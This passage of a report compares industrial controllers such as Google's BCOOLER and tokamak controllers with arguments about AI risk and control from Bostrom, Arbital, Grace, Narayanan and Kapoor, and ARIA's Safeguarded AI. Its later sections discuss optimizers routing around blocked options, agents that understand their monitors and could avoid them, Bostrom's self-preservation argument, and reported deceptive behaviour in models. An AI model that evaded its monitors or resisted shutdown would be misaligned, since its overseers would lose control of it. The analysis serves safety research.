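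These writers differ in how confident they are. Russell says only that the result "may be highly undesirable", and Bostrom's 2012 paper warns of a danger without giving a probability. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, his later book's thesis is that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. Arbital goes further and predicts disaster by default if developers keep their current attitudes.

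### From possible to probable

Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, objected that the standard scenarios are hard to map onto plausible systems. In a typical story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other, and then somebody gives it a simple goal. In machine learning, developers usually choose the goal or the feedback first, and the system then improves gradually. BCOOLER fits his description, since its energy score stayed the same while its predictions improved. Garfinkel concluded that the published arguments were not decisive, but he still thought AI safety deserved more work than it was getting.

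In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace asks how goal-directed a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. She imagines a range that starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also control the windows. A system much further along the range would take every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 °F, by upgrading the house, paying for research and eventually building a mining empire. Grace argues that a system can be very useful while being far less goal-directed than that. If strong optimizers are hard to use without damage, buyers also have a reason to prefer weaker ones.

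Most of the controllers in this report are much like thermostats. TCV's frozen network turns readings into voltages, like the systems of "if X, then Y" reflexes that Grace describes. BCOOLER searches, but only among settings of cooling equipment.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI x-risk avoids them. They think current alignment techniques, which aim to give AI the goals its developers intend, are probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe.

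The control cases can't settle this dispute, because both sides would have expected them to go well. Arbital itself calls the problem much less severe for systems that are not advanced. Suppose a pessimist would have given a cooling controller a 95 percent chance of a clean trial and an optimist 99 percent. After a clean trial, someone undecided between the two views should move from 50 to about 51 percent in the optimist's favour.

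The cases do provide evidence on the separate steps. BCOOLER's score left out the building's temperature, which supports the claim that objectives are incomplete. The cases also give some support to the claim about optimization. MPC tends to settle where limits meet, and on EXL-50U the network drove four coil currents close to zero because the reward did not cover the plasma's shape.

These cases count against a sweeping version of the claim about limits. An optimizer can run safely on an incomplete objective once engineers add constraints, at least if it is like the ones here. This doesn't show that the objective alone was safe. BCOOLER would have scored best by switching everything off, but its action constraints ruled that out.

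### Envelopes as ordinary engineering

An optimist can accept that objectives are incomplete and still reject the conclusion, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

Their methods would be familiar to a process engineer. They suggest fail-safes and circuit breakers, which work much like a plant's trips, and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task needs. Like Google's cooling engineers, they doubt that a person should approve every action, because the person tends to start approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They note that engineers already build narrow automatic tools for very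 fast tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, while people control the overall system. The tokamak experiments divide the work in the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that dangerous literal-mindedness would show up early. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Operators at Yokkaichi and the Chinese data centre similarly introduced their systems in stages.

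They expect companies and regulators to keep these habits. A badly controlled product makes little business sense, and regulation can make companies pay for accidents when they could otherwise push the cost onto others. Their example is self-driving cars, where Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence.

The strongest argument for this view is that it doesn't require good objectives. The process industries have run imperfect controllers for decades by assuming they will sometimes fail.

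The same industries also show how protection decays. At Buncefield, a missing padlock disabled the last safeguard, and the Toledo refinery added no automatic protection after a nearly identical fault three years before its fatal fire. Both companies worked under safety regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, but their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Their first essay leaves out military AI and treats arms races as a reason its optimism might prove wrong.

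AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of AI forecasters, specifically disputes that control is enough without alignment.

### Limits that come with a proof

Some researchers hope to put AI inside limits that a computer can verify. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general framework for this in *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024). Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a programme on the idea at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

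The approach needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification of acceptable behaviour and a certificate that proves the specification holds in the model. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. For the tank in the section on filters, for example, someone had to work out that 3000 − *h* − *q*²/2 must stay at or above zero, but a short calculation can check whether a given command keeps it there. An AI could search for a certificate and a small, trusted program could check it, so people would not have to trust the AI.

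A specification might cap the probability of some harm relative to its probability if the system did nothing. For physical equipment, the current plan includes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. This design is close to the Simplex architecture.

The programme has changed a lot since 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI for it because every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway, so the £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead.

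In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the plan for the programme of that name, Nora Ammann puts cybersecurity first. The original plan concentrated on physical control systems, which the programme now aims to reach as the tools mature. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Dalrymple's reason for the change of plan was that AI had improved faster than expected, so the change doesn't count against the technical idea. But it does weaken the hope that society will insist on such limits. The 2024 plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", and Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely.

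Ammann notes that as more of the checking becomes automatic, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. A valid proof that the water stays below 45 °F does not ensure safety if the limit should have been 40 °F, and BCOOLER's list showed how easily people get such limits wrong.

### When engineers block one route

Sceptics can accept all the good records and argue that the conditions explain them. Engineers understood the physics, gave the optimizers few actions, and did not include the people who could switch them off in the optimizers' calculations. A more capable system might operate under none of these conditions. Bostrom adds that an agent might cooperate only for as long as cooperation served its goal, in which case its good record would be a poor guide to its behaviour once the situation changed.

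Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains how limits themselves might fail. If an optimizer's best option is harmful and its designers forbid only that option, the next best may be a similar one that does the same harm. In the page's example, an AI that has to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When its programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine. When they ban every drug it might administer, it plans to pay people to administer the drugs instead. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, this happens basically because the forbidden option probably had a high score, and similar options tend to score well too.

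Equally careful engineering might be enough for a weak optimizer and not for a strong one. Suppose 500 harmful routes score better than any harmless one, and engineers block each with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others. A weak optimizer that finds only 5 of these routes has a 95 percent chance of finding all 5 blocked. A strong one that finds all 500 has a chance of 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 percent, of finding them all blocked. Tests with the weak optimizer would probably make the limits look complete.

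The independence assumption matters a lot because one good limit can block many routes to harm at once. The heroin story goes badly partly because the programmers keep forbidding particular methods, whereas a cooling engineer limits the harmful quantity itself. The same temperature limit applies no matter how an optimizer might overheat the water, provided that the sensor and the prediction are right.

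According to Arbital, the problem should arise only when the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is too complicated for people to describe all the relevant alternatives, and people cannot define exactly what they value there. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet these conditions, because anyone who forbids the centre square can check that no other move amounts to playing the centre. A chiller plant is far more complicated, but its commands still form a list that a computer can filter.

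The control cases are full of examples in a trivial sense. Each time BCOOLER's filter removed the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, the controller took the next best one that passed. This is how constrained optimization is supposed to work, and it does no harm when the limit covers what people care about.

None of the published cases clearly shows a controller switching to another version of a harm after the first was blocked. The closest is probably the EAST simulation. The designers added a bonus to the objective so that the controller would not simply hold the initial plasma, and the controller then stretched the plasma much faster than scheduled. The designers thought this new departure from the plan was helpful.

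In the failed tearing experiment on DIII-D, the controller found no way to work around the lower bound on beam power, which may have contributed to losing the plasma. It had never encountered this bound in training, and it was not learning during the shot.

The absence of a clear example is weak evidence against the pattern, because the trials gave it few chances to appear. It can appear only after someone forbids an action that the optimizer would otherwise choose, and in every revision that Luo and colleagues describe, the engineers loosened a limit that had been too strict. A trial that repeatedly tightened limits and recorded what the controller did next would provide much stronger evidence.

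Some researchers draw a different lesson from the thought experiment. In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing a goal and patching out its bad solutions looks doomed, and he doubted for that reason that sensible developers would build advanced AI that way. But refineries and cooling plants do use a simple score with a list of exclusions, which works because their engineers can say fairly completely what to exclude.

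### Five properties that decide how far the cases reach

| Property | Controllers in these cases | A general AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of actions | 12 settings in BCOOLER, 19 voltages on TCV | Text, code and whatever these can affect |
| Horizon | 15-minute forecasts in BCOOLER, one-second training episodes for TCV | As long as the task it receives |
| Knowledge of the envelope | At most, the limits in its own calculation | Potentially its monitors and operators too |
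| Reversibility | Good in cooling, poor in refineries and large tokamaks | Varies from one action to the next |
| Safe states | Mostly measurable and known in advance | Clear for some software, unclear for many human aims |

BCOOLER's grid contained about 10 million commands, but each was a set of 12 values, and a rule such as "no chiller above 52 °F" covers millions of them. An agent writing a 100-word message from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10<sup>400</sup> possible strings. Most are nonsense, but no short list of numerical limits separates harmless messages from harmful ones.

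The two sides largely agree on the remedy. Arbital recommends restricting an AI to approved kinds of action instead of forbidding bad ones, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's least privilege. BCOOLER's permitted setpoints are a small working example. The two sides disagree more about whether companies will accept a narrow system when a broad one is worth more. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but expect the resulting risks to hold companies back. Google stopped requiring human approval of each cooling action partly because it took too much effort. It added other protections at the same time, which supports the optimists, but good protections were available for cooling.

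Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to goals that extend into the future. A controller that scores only the next 15 minutes gains nothing from making a shutdown tomorrow less likely. Grace similarly argues that taking over the world makes sense only for an agent with long-term goals, and she doubts that buyers have much reason to pay for very long-term goals.

BCOOLER's engineers kept its horizon short partly by choice, leaving decisions with lasting effects to written rules. Developers of AI agents are moving towards longer tasks. Ammann cites a test in which a model rebuilt a 16,000-line program, a job that might take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. A task of a few weeks is much shorter than the plans in Bostrom's scenarios, but long enough that switching the agent off halfway would affect the result. Even Narayanan and Kapoor single out reinforcement learning on one objective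 over a long horizon as a notorious source of misalignment, though they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings.

In the control cases, knowing the real limits usually helps, as the failed tearing experiment suggests. But these controllers can only treat a limit as a fixed fact about the plant. An agent that understood its monitors could also treat them as something its actions can change or avoid, and the same information would then help it get around them. This isn't purely hypothetical, since Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, though they treat it as an engineering problem for developers to address. None of the trials described here tested an envelope against an optimizer that could reason about it, so they offer the optimists almost no support on this point.

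**Reversibility.** BCOOLER's engineers could correct a bad limit and try again the next day, and the TCV tokamak can run another plasma after 15 minutes. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists having no second try as a feature of the failures he fears most. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption depends on early mistakes being small enough to learn from.

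Refineries show that people can manage irreversible dangers too, using shutdown systems that act before the damage happens. Designers of AI agents can copy part of this by making actions easy to undo, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, or by delaying actions that are hard to undo. For example, an agent's payment can wait for a second check, but information is harder to take back once the agent has published it.

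A shutdown system needs a state that is safe to move to, and a sensor that shows when to move. Stopping an AI agent is not always safe, because one that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable. It is also hard to write a test that detects harms such as misleading a customer. Arbital points out that even the single word "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules.

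Some limits can be learned instead of written by hand. Grace observes that AI has learned what human faces look like better than most people could describe them, and suggests it might learn human values similarly well. That could help with harms that people find easier to recognize than to define, such as the violations facility managers recognized in BCOOLER's plants. But a learned limit is only a prediction, and an optimizer that searches widely tends to select the harmful actions that the prediction wrongly classes as safe.
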